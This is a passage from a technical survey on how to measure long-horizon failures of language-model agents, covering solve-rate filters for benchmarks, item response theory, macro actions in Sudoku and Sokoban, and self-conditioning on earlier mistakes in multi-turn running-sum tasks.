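Some filters give the model several tries and keep a task if any of them succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, distinguishes this standard, called pass@k, from pass^k, which requires success on all k tries. It also measures whether a model solves every one of a group of closely related variants. For a task with true solve rate p and independent tries,

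pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four tries, but only a 0.8% chance of solving it all four times. More tries therefore make an "at least once" filter weaker. In the pool above, the tasks that pass this filter have a true success rate of 64%, only slightly higher than the unfiltered pool's 60%.

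*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) kept easy and medium physics problems in its datasets only if GPT-5 solved them on the first attempt, but allowed up to three attempts at hard ones. A problem that GPT-5 solves 30% of the time would pass the one-attempt rule 30% of the time and the three-attempt rule 66% of the time. If a multi-turn evaluation used the same rules, the harder tasks would look more sensitive to length because the model was already less reliable on them.

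One success is still useful evidence that a problem has no serious fault, which is what this filter was meant to check. In a Sudoku with thirty empty cells, it's also good evidence that the model worked out the digits, because guessing would almost never fill all thirty correctly. But one success doesn't show that the model can do this reliably, as an agent must if it has to plan afresh on every turn.

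### The model that does the filtering

Filtering tasks by whether one model solves them in a single turn provides evidence only about that model. Another model may fail the same task in a single turn, so its failure on the multi-turn version could come from weak reasoning. Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own single-turn score.

The choice of filtering model can also affect rankings. The quantum field theory paper acknowledges that problems filtered by GPT-5 are likely to favour GPT-5's family, and says that this would undermine their use as a benchmark. Later models that share training data or methods with the filtering model could also be favoured. Such a benchmark also omits the problems that the filtering model could not solve, so it may miss later improvements in reasoning.

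*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, then checked this filter for this kind of bias. The paper compared 15 models from those families with three general-purpose models from other families, reasoning that a systematic bias would put all five families ahead. It attributes a large difference between the groups to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. But group averages can't easily show whether the filter favours Claude or Claude is simply safer.

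A cleaner test changes only the model used to filter the tasks. Researchers have mostly run such tests on the opposite kind of filter, which keeps the tasks that models fail.

### Keeping only what models fail

Designers keep only the tasks a model fails in order to make a benchmark hard, usually because the best models already score near the top of existing ones. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Such a filter can remove examples that test skills the task requires, because the filtering model already has those skills. A new model can also make as many mistakes as the old one and still score higher if its mistakes are different, because the filter has removed the examples that would expose them.

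In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the method with 18 language models of the time. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples, removed the examples the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. In one dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model.

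The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. When the test was filtered using a model's own pretrained version, that model usually fell several places and never rose. Part of the instability is probably noise, since small differences can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%, where guessing on MNLI would score about 33%. Stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed.

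Li measured the penalty for taking part in more recent benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, requires, among other criteria, that fewer than half of a panel of models solve each task. One model's result affects whether a task is kept only when the other models' results leave it exactly at the threshold. The benchmark then keeps the task if the model fails it and drops the task if the model solves it, so taking part in the selection can never raise the model's score on those same answers. If a benchmark instead keeps the tasks that models solve, taking part can never lower the model's score.

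Using stored results from many models and randomly chosen panels, Li found that a member of an eight-model panel lost 4.1 points on BigCodeBench, while a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.4. With eight models, the loss was only 1.2 points when the member was scored on the same tasks in another prompt format, using answers that had not counted in the vote. The loss is smaller on new answers because of regression to the mean, and the rest reflects the model's persistent weaknesses. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, other models in that family scored about 0.7 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

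These effects are small compared with the gaps between strong and weak models, but they could change the order of closely ranked models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, tried to avoid them by filtering with five open-weight models and evaluating different, proprietary ones. No evaluated model is then penalized for its own vote, though a proprietary model related to one of the five could still be at a disadvantage.

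Keeping only the questions that models miss also raises the share of broken questions. Suppose that 5% of candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and that models miss all of these but only 20% of the sound ones. Then 21% of the questions kept would be broken. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, found that eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average after the corrections, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

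Human review can catch some of these errors. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested four models on 2,200 candidate questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. These included 147 that all four models had missed, which could have been hard, ambiguous or invalid. A success filter, by contrast, removes most impossible tasks, but it removes the hard ones too.

Keeping only the tasks that models fail also makes it hard to separate length from reasoning. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), an agent benchmark, started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too highly on them to be told apart. It groups tasks into simulated settings called worlds, so it kept the ten worlds that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Low scores don't show whether those worlds need harder deductions, more actions or more searching, so the final benchmark may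 select for any mixture of the three.

### Estimating difficulty without discarding tasks

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that agent m solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bⱼ))),

where θₘ is the agent's ability and bⱼ is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises its chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

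*CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on defensive computer security, fitted this model to 250 tasks that every agent had attempted four times. The model predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents on a task of median difficulty. It also predicted that the strongest agent would solve each of 66 tasks (uncertainty range 48 to 78) less than half the time. The benchmark obtained this difficulty scale without having to discard any tasks, and a single lucky success changes a task's estimated difficulty instead of deciding whether the task is kept.

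The method needs results from agents of varied ability. If every agent solves a task, the results show only that it is easy for all of them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks using 12 models chosen for their wide range of ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that many major agent benchmarks don't release results for each task, so outsiders often can't make such estimates from published data.

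A single difficulty number also combines several factors. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that its estimates may include whether a task is feasible, how strictly it is graded and how familiar it is to the models. A long task with easy reasoning can also get the same number as a short task with hard reasoning. *BRIDGE* (2026) ties its difficulty scale to how long humans take, which makes the numbers easier to interpret but still mixes length with reasoning difficulty.

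One could apply the theory here by entering the single-turn and multi-turn versions of each task as separate items. The difference in their difficulties would then estimate how much harder the task becomes when played turn by turn. Suppose the multi-turn version is harder by one unit. An agent whose ability is one unit above the single-turn difficulty would see its success rate drop from 73% to 50%, while an agent three units above it would drop only from 95% to 88%. The weaker agent loses more percentage points even though the added difficulty is the same for both.

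This calculation assumes that a model's performance in both formats can be described by a single ability. If some models reason well in one response but handle long interactions badly, the designer would have to estimate two abilities for each model.

### Filtering tasks for training

Reinforcement learning also uses solve rates to choose tasks, but it keeps those that the model solves only some of the time. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task if every run succeeds or every run fails. With eight runs, a task with a solve rate of 0.5 has a 99% chance of producing both successes and failures, compared with 8% for a task with a solve rate of 0.99.

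*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the variance of a task's reward approximately determines the learning signal from that task. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the model solves the task with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The paper's method keeps only tasks with measured solve rates in a middle range, such as 0.25 to 0.75, and updates the selection during training. Models trained this way overtook those trained with ordinary GRPO in fewer than half as many updates.

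Other projects filter once before training. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) had the model attempt each problem five times and generally kept the problems it solved one to four times. Running agents this often takes a lot of compute, so for questions that require web searches, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) used a test that needs less. It had a strong model answer each question 32 times from memory and kept the questions the model seldom got right.

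Keeping a task that a model solved only by luck matters less in a training set than in a benchmark. If the model then always fails the task during training, this mainly wastes computation, and a later round of filtering can remove the task. A benchmark has to stay the same while models change, so a task kept by mistake remains and can lead to a wrong conclusion about why agents fail.

Kim and colleagues used their filter both to give the model puzzles it could learn from and to rule out a lack of reasoning ability. A single success is enough for the first purpose, but the second requires fresh single-turn attempts. Sets filtered to a middle range of success rates are even less suitable for measuring the model used to select them, because its single-turn score will be near 50% however capable it is.

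## What changes when an agent may take several actions in one turn?

A success filter and a retest can show that a model can solve a puzzle in one response. To test whether the model fails the longer version because of the number of turns, a designer can use the compressed-horizon setting, in which macro actions keep the puzzle the same and change only how many moves fit into a turn.

### From goal distance to number of turns

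If the goal distance is d and the agent may submit up to K atomic actions per turn, it needs at least d/K turns, rounded up. A Sudoku with 24 empty cells takes at least 24 turns at one cell per turn, six turns at four cells per turn, and five turns at five cells per turn, with four cells left for the last turn.

A fixed macro action always contains K atomic actions, while a flexible one may contain fewer, which gives the agent partial control over the number of turns.

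Macro actions also differ in how much of the work they leave to the agent. An agent that submits "up, up, left" has chosen every move itself. If it submits "craft a pickaxe" in a game like Minecraft, the software works out the moves. A test of interaction length therefore needs lists of atomic moves, because they change only the timing of feedback, while high-level commands remove decisions from the task.

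Subgoals can look like macro actions without shortening the interaction. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a plan as a series of subgoals and then works through them with atomic actions. The system succeeded on 83.4% of WebShop tasks, against 67.4% for the best reinforcement-learning method in the comparison. Since the agent still acts one step at a time, that gain can't come from packing several actions into a turn.

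### A Sudoku with 24 empty cells

Suppose an agent fills each cell correctly with probability 0.98 and can't repair a mistake. If its only possible errors are in choosing digits, it fills all 24 cells correctly with probability 0.98²⁴, or 62%, whether it takes 24 turns or six.

Now suppose each turn carries a further 1% risk, for example that the agent misreads the updated grid or formats its response badly. The success rate becomes

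0.98²⁴ × 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of turns. That is 48% with 24 turns and 58% with six. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the 18 turns that the agent no longer takes.

The comparison therefore measures the effect of the number of turns but not the number of actions, which is the same in both versions. Finding no gap between the versions wouldn't show that length is harmless. Even with no risk per turn, this agent fails 38% of puzzles with 24 empty cells and only 18% of those with ten.

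The calculation also assumes that the agent is just as accurate when it fills four cells at a time. If its accuracy fell by one percentage point, to 0.97 per cell, the six-turn version would succeed 45% of the time, slightly less often than the 24-turn version.

### What a longer action adds

Accuracy is likely to change because the agent has to work out four digits before each response instead of one. If each response has a token limit, six turns also allow only a quarter as many total tokens as 24 turns.

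The number of choices grows as well. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, there are four possible moves but 65,536 possible lists of eight moves. A model that has learned to pick a good next move may not have learned to pick a good list of moves.

With fixed-length macro actions, the agent may overshoot the goal. If it is two moves away and has to submit four, it can reach the goal and then leave it, unless the environment ends the game as soon as the agent succeeds.

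The agent also acts without seeing the states between its actions, which engineers call open-loop execution. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Sokoban puzzle that takes ten moves to solve. The agent submitted "left, left, left, up". The first two moves put it directly below a box that it could have pushed up towards its target. The third pushed another box into a corner, from which no move can free it, and the fourth ran into a wall. The agent saw the result only after all four moves, and it used its five remaining turns on a puzzle that could no longer be solved.

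### When is it safe to act without looking?

In a deterministic, fully observable task, open-loop execution (acting without seeing intermediate results) loses no information in principle, because the agent can work out each state itself. Sudoku is especially well suited to this, because a digit that is certain now will still be certain after the agent has correctly filled three other cells. The agent can submit all four digits without working out the intermediate grids.

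Sokoban is just as deterministic, but the effect of a move depends on where the player and the boxes are. The agent has to simulate how each move changes the board, and models make mistakes in doing so. If K is at least as large as d, the agent can submit the whole solution at once, and the task becomes a single-turn proxy. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) found that models' plans deteriorated in this format once a solution needed more than 25 moves, even on Sokoban puzzles simplified to make the state easy to track.

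When a task hides information that an agent needs, the agent has to observe it, because even careful simulation can't supply it. One ScienceWorld task in *PACE* asks the agent to find out whether an apricot conducts electricity, then to put it in a yellow box if it does and a purple box if it doesn't. An agent that had to submit eight actions per turn sent five commands to wire up a circuit, one to look at the light bulb, and one to put the apricot in the yellow box. All five wiring commands failed because they didn't name the terminals. The bulb stayed off, but the apricot still went into the yellow box, and this wrong answer ended the run on the third of 18 turns.

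That failure occurred because the agent committed to an answer before it could have any evidence, not because the deduction was hard or the interaction was long. Agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, made a milder version of the same mistake. They planned to go to a cabinet, open it and take out a mug before they knew whether the cabinet held one.

### Letting the model choose when to look

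Li, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images and text, to choose how many actions to take before observing the environment again. Each turn, the model writes a list of eight actions and chooses whether the environment should carry out the first one, two, four or all eight. They trained it first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, with a strict limit on turns.

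The researchers then overrode the trained model's choice of how many actions to take and carried out a fixed number from its list every turn. This number doesn't affect the list the model writes in a given state, so the override changes only how much of each list is carried out. Asking a model for a shorter or longer list would be a less controlled test, because it might then propose different actions.

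| Task | Turns allowed | Best fixed number of actions | Success with that number | Success when the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding Puzzle | 15 | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% |
| Sokoban | 6 | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 9 | 4 or 7 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 9 | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| ScienceWorld, short | 6 | 6 | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 9 | 5 or 7 | 58.2% | 69.1% |
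| ScienceWorld, long | 18 | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% |

The model solved more puzzles of every kind when it chose how many actions to take each turn than when it had to use the best fixed number, even though the researchers picked that number after seeing the results. The percentages imply 64 test puzzles of each kind, so the Sokoban gain would be only two puzzles. The other gains probably overstate the value of choosing, because the model had trained with that freedom and was then tested without it. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 48.4% of the sliding puzzles with its best fixed number, slightly more than it did afterwards.

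An agent that chooses how many actions to take each turn can, in principle, always match one that uses the best fixed number, and it can do better if a different number would help at some positions. Suppose an agent with a fixed number reaches a certain position in a share ρ of its runs, and taking a different number of actions there would raise its chance of success by Δ. Changing the number only at that position raises the overall success rate by ρΔ. For example, if the position comes up in 30% of runs, and taking fewer actions before observing the result raises the chance of success there from 40% to 60%, the overall success rate rises by six percentage points. Li, Yang and colleagues prove the general result, and add that training may not find the better policy.

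Models without such training often didn't find it. When GPT-5.6-Terra chose how many actions to take each turn, it solved 57.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 43.8% using its best fixed number. On the short ScienceWorld tasks, it scored 46.3% when choosing for itself and 58.2% with its best fixed number. A score with flexible macro actions therefore partly measures how well a model chooses when to check the results of its actions, a separate skill from solving the puzzle.

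The trained model's gains may depend on checking the environment at a few well-chosen points. On the medium ScienceWorld tasks, it chose eight actions in 82.9% of its turns, yet it beat the version that always carried out eight by 20 points.

*PACE* also gives some evidence against the assumption of constant accuracy. For the two puzzles, a solving program checked how often a list of h moves stayed on a shortest route to the goal. If moves within a list were as reliable as single moves, and independent of one another, this rate would be the single-move rate raised to the power h. For longer lists, the actual rate was lower than this. Leaving a shortest route isn't always a serious mistake, since a sliding tile can slide back, but the result suggests that accuracy per move falls when the agent can't see the board.

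### When a limit on turns is also a limit on moves

The turn limits in *PACE* make its results hard to use as evidence about interaction length. With six turns, a Sokoban agent can make six moves if it is allowed one per turn, or 48 if it is allowed eight. At one move per turn, even a perfect agent cannot solve a puzzle that needs ten moves.

Li, Yang and colleagues also tested nine models without training them on the tasks. At one move per turn, none solved more than one Sokoban puzzle. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 1.6% of the puzzles with one move, 17.2% with two, 32.8% with four and 43.8% with eight. Much of this rise must come from the larger number of moves, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that needing more turns hurts performance.

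Claude Sonnet 5's results on ScienceWorld show that this can be misleading. The researchers grouped the tasks by the length of a reference solution and allowed more turns for tasks with longer solutions.

| Group | Actions in the reference solution | Turns allowed | Success at 1 action per turn | At 4 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6–22 | 6 | 10.4% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| Medium | 23–32 | 9 | 31.5% | 53.7% | 63.0% |
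| Long | 35–153 | 18 | 70.0% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

At one action per turn, the "long" tasks were by far the easiest. Claude solved 70% of them in at most 18 actions, although every reference solution has at least 35, so the references must be much longer than the goal distance. Going from one action per turn to four made the most difference on the short tasks, which had the tightest limit. Allowing eight actions per turn instead of one did not improve results on the long tasks.

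A few extra steps can raise an agent's score. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on agents trained on text games that take four steps to solve. The agents reached 55% success with a limit of six steps and 73% with a limit of eight, and higher limits made almost no further difference. If a designer introduced two-step macro actions and kept the limit at six turns, the agent would have up to 12 steps, and its score could rise for that reason alone.

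*RAGEN* (2025) trained agents with different limits on the number of actions per turn and got the best results with five or six, especially on larger Sokoban boards. This is evidence about the effect of turns only if the total number of moves stayed the same.

A fairer design limits atomic actions instead. In the Sudoku with 24 empty cells, each version could allow 30 entries, with enough turns to use them all. The agent that fills one cell per turn would then have the same room for mistakes as the agent that fills four.

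### Replacing the missing states

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests more directly how much an agent's performance suffers when it can't see the intermediate states. The researchers cut expert solutions into groups of 1, 3, 5, 10 or all remaining moves, and trained a model that can produce both text and images. One version writes only the moves, while the other also draws the board it expects after each move and uses that picture to choose the next one. Both versions were trained on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and tested on puzzles with four. They were also tested on Pacman, in which a ghost chases the player, using larger boards than in training.

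| Moves before the next real view | Sokoban, moves only | Sokoban, with pictures | Pacman, moves only | Pacman, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 47% | – | 84% |
| 3 | 10% | 53% | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 2% | 40% | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 7% |
| All | 0% | 19% | 0% | 6% |

Fewer turns seriously hurt performance here, whereas Kim and colleagues found that macro actions helped on Sudoku. The results are compatible because a Sudoku agent can fill in several cells it is sure of without picturing the grids in between, but a Sokoban agent can't safely push a box without knowing where it stands. The Sokoban model also learned from expert moves rather than from a reward at the end of a run, so there was no credit assignment problem for shorter runs to solve.

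In a further test with five moves per turn, the researchers replaced the model's imagined pictures with true ones. Success rose from 40% to 43% in Sokoban, from 40% to 69% in a maze, and from 37% to 81% in Pacman. These scores are close to the 47%, 62% and 84% the model reached with one move per turn. Most of the drop in success in the maze and in Pacman therefore came from wrong pictures, and very little came from grouping the moves. In Sokoban the model's own pictures were almost as useful as the true ones, while the ghost in Pacman was evidently much harder to predict.

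Replacing the images with blank ones cut success in Sokoban to 1%. This is weaker evidence, because the model's training included no blank images and it might have failed only because they were unfamiliar.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no training on these puzzles, was less sensitive to the number of moves per turn. It solved 32% of the Sokoban puzzles at one move per turn, 20% at five, and 21% when it had to submit all its moves at once. A strong general model can presumably simulate some of the moves in its reasoning, so how much open-loop execution lowers the solve rate depends on the model as well as the task.

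How much an agent plans before committing to its actions also affects its score. On a set of two-box puzzles with traps that become apparent only later, agents had to submit the whole solution at once. A model that had learned to imagine one plan solved 22%, while a version that had learned from the same puzzles to compare two plans solved 60%. If macro actions prompt an agent to plan more carefully, a higher score may reflect the extra planning rather than the smaller number of turns.

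### A precedent in robot learning

Researchers were already shortening horizons in other kinds of reinforcement learning. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps of earlier behaviour per task. On four hard tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes, standard methods often stopped improving far below full success, no matter how much data was used.

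The "combination lock" task is designed to study length by itself. It is a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every state involves the same kind of choice, so a longer lock gives the agent more to memorise but no harder deductions.

A standard algorithm learns the value of each state from its current estimate for the next one, so errors near the end pass back along the whole chain of states. Park, Frans and colleagues compared it with a version that looks 64 states ahead, which shortens the chain in a lock of 4,096 states to 64 links. As the lock grew, the standard algorithm's performance fell faster than the other version's, and its estimates became much less accurate. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

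The agent in this experiment still chose one action at a time. Looking further ahead shortened the chain of learning updates but not the interaction. Macro actions may likewise help in training only because they make learning easier.

The researchers also split the policy into one part that picks a subgoal and another that moves towards it. This helped on different tasks. Their method SHARSA combines both kinds of shortening and was the only one to make real progress on all four robot tasks, though it didn't master them all.

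*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained by imitation got worse at reaching nearby goals when their training examples had more distant ones, but distance alone could not explain the whole decline. The paper proposes that the critical factor is how closely the goal is related to the right next action.

### Which unit should a benchmark count?

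Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, object to benchmarks that use predefined macro actions, which are commands that each stand for a long series of moves. They argue that these commands create "an illusion of long-horizon planning" in tests built on Minecraft, StarCraft II and Red Dead Redemption II, because the agent makes far fewer decisions than the number of steps suggests. They surveyed 163 benchmarks and found that fewer than 2.5% reach 100,000 steps. Their own benchmark has language models play Atari games from written descriptions, one basic action at a time.

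The objection is sound when a benchmark counts moves that the software chose. If each command sets off 200 small movements, an agent that gives ten commands has made ten decisions, not 2,000. The objection is much weaker when the agent submits a list of atomic moves, because the agent still decides on each one.

The smallest action isn't always the natural unit either. *TextAtari* gives the model about five descriptions per second of play. An Atari console draws about 60 frames per second, so each choice presumably covers about a dozen frames and is already a small macro action. A large number of tiny decisions also doesn't guarantee a demanding test of planning, since many of them may hardly affect the result. The experiments stopped at 1,000 steps to save cost. The three small models scored below 10% of human performance in more than 90% of the scenarios, so we can't tell from their scores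 whether they failed because of the length or because of the games themselves.

The right unit of length depends on the question. A designer should count turns to learn whether an agent keeps track of its goal through many exchanges, but atomic actions to learn how errors build up in the work itself. *UltraHorizon* (2025), which tests how agents explore unfamiliar environments, counts only their interactions with the environment and excludes taking notes, checking the current state and running Python code. Chen and colleagues ask what fails when a task no longer fits in one context window or one uninterrupted attempt. A few very long documents could push a task past that limit as easily as a thousand short actions.

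Agents that write code can perform several operations in one action, even if the benchmark's designer didn't plan for it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) counts the shell commands in each action on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and the calls to other programs in each action on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One action often contains several of these commands or calls, and the paper counts a call inside a loop once, however many times the loop runs. An agent that writes a script to rename 500 files may finish in one turn, while an agent that renames one file per turn needs 500. If a benchmark reports only turns, the same job will look 500 times longer for the second agent.

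## Do models still fail on long tasks when they are given the plan?

Macro actions shorten the interaction without changing the puzzle. Sinha and colleagues instead kept the task long and removed the need to plan. Their prompt contains every fact the model needs, and each turn specifies which facts to use and what to do with them, so any remaining failures can't be due to the model not finding the solution.

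They distinguish planning, which is deciding on the steps, from execution, which is carrying them out. They suspected that researchers had mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, for example in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, where models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

### Keeping a running sum

The prompt holds a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names K of these words. The model looks up their values, adds them to its running total, which starts at 0, and replies with the new total. With K = 2, three turns might go like this:

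| Turn | Words | Values | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 88, −31 | 0 + 88 − 31 = 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | −64, −32 | 57 − 64 − 32 = −39 |
| 3 | adult, fault | 84, −19 | −39 + 84 − 19 = 26 |

Each word is one step, made up of a lookup and an addition, so

task length = number of turns × K.

These six steps could also take six turns with one word per turn, or one turn with six words. A designer can therefore use fewer turns with more work in each, or the reverse, while keeping the total work the same.

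Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given point. Step accuracy measures whether each update is correct given the model's previous answer. If the model wrongly answered 67 on the first turn and −29 on the second, the second update would count as correct, because 67 − 64 − 32 = −29.

### Failure within 15 turns

The main experiment used one word per turn and seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to give the total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its step accuracy were constant, completing 50% of runs without a mistake over 15 turns would imply a step accuracy of about 0.955.

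First-turn accuracy makes the models look better than they are, because the total starts at 0 and the first answer is just the value of the first word, so no addition is needed. But Sinha and colleagues also tested the operations separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a value and at adding two random numbers when they had no total to carry from turn to turn. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it was worse again when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty comes from combining the operations while carrying a total forward.

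Some of that decline may come from larger numbers. After 100 turns the total has a standard deviation of about 570, so even in this simple task, late turns usually involve three-digit additions and are slightly harder than early ones.

### Do mistakes breed more mistakes?

Step accuracy fell as the runs went on. This could be because the input grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

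With an error-free history, models of up to 32 billion parameters were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. The paper attributes this to the longer input, though larger totals and the easy first turn could also contribute. The comparison between histories is easier to interpret because they have the same length and differ only in how many answers are wrong. Models were less accurate when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since mistakes are a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes.

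A model that noticed a planted error and restored the true total would also count as wrong on that turn, because step accuracy measures whether the model updated the previous total correctly. This probably explains little of the drop, since even much larger models could not reliably add more than six values in one turn, let alone a hundred, without writing out their reasoning.

Size helped with long inputs but not with self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in it rose. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer, stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than to continue the text. It may also be because the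 software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they began each turn without it. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, with that reasoning kept in the history, still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, because the checking used up the context and introduced new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but it would harm an agent that needs a fact from fifty turns ago.

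A wrong value in the history can also cause wrong answers without any new mistake by the model. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one of its numbers by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before every message corrected the numbering within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

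Those 400 turns are many more than Qwen3-32B managed with the running sum, so a large number of turns evidently wasn't enough to make the smaller model fail. Adding 1 is much easier than looking up a value and adding it. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in every run.

### Do agents behave the same way?

Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are weak evidence because a transcript seldom shows whether an agent that repeats a mistake is copying its history or lacks the ability to do better.

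Wang and colleagues cite a more careful comparison of repeated runs of the same tasks from *The Tool Decathlon*. Controlling for the model and the task, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the usual path if the agent's previous call was too. But an unusual call isn't always a mistake, and once an agent has left the usual path, a sensible next call may also be unusual.

Planted mistakes also affect multiple-choice questions. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation, and more than 75% of their own wrong answers repeated one they had seen. With only three wrong options per question, some repetition would happen by chance. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models that write code. They tended to reproduce their failed program when shown it, and usually did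 better with a fresh attempt. The smallest model scored 6.1 points lower when asked to reflect on what had gone wrong than when it simply tried again.

### What happens to the constant-accuracy model

The formula pᵗ assumes that accuracy is constant and independent across turns. Self-conditioning violates that assumption, but it can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Task accuracy counts only runs without a mistake, and until its first mistake a model has no errors of its own to influence it. These early failures must come from the model's ordinary error rate, plus any effect of longer inputs and larger numbers.

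Suppose a model is right 99% of the time until its first mistake and 90% of the time afterwards. By turn 100, its average step accuracy has fallen from 99% to about 93%, but 37% of runs reach turn 100 without a mistake, the same share as if accuracy had stayed at 99%. Multiplying the average accuracies at each turn gives only about 1%, which is too low because the errors cluster in runs that have already gone wrong.

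Self-conditioning therefore matters most on tasks that an agent can still complete after a mistake. Further errors are irrelevant if the first one ends the task, but when the agent can recover, a tendency to repeat mistakes can make it fail a task that it would otherwise have finished late.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), models did much better than the formula predicts. The benchmark links subtasks that call software services into chains. Based on how often models solved each subtask separately, they should have completed 41.4% of twenty-subtask chains, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from grading, since a chain can pass despite an earlier error that nothing later depends on. The paper also cites correlation between subtasks, since a model that succeeds on the early subtasks in a simulated setting tends to succeed on the later ones.

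### Many short turns or one long one

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of steps and varied K, the number of words per turn. Performance depended on how the steps were divided, and the pattern differed between models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn and badly in between. Predicting whether a model will complete a task therefore requires knowing how the steps are divided into turns as well as how many steps there are.

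They also measured how many words a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six, while the best reasoning models of 2025 managed hundreds or thousands. The last column converts these lengths into error rates, assuming constant accuracy.

| Model (2025) | Words added in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
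| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These figures are rough because testing the leading models was expensive, so each had only 20 to 50 runs. The single-turn version is a somewhat different task, because a model that sees all the words at once can add them in any order or group them into subtotals. Sinha and colleagues repeated the single-turn test with products of small matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Without written reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices, and with it they did substantially better.

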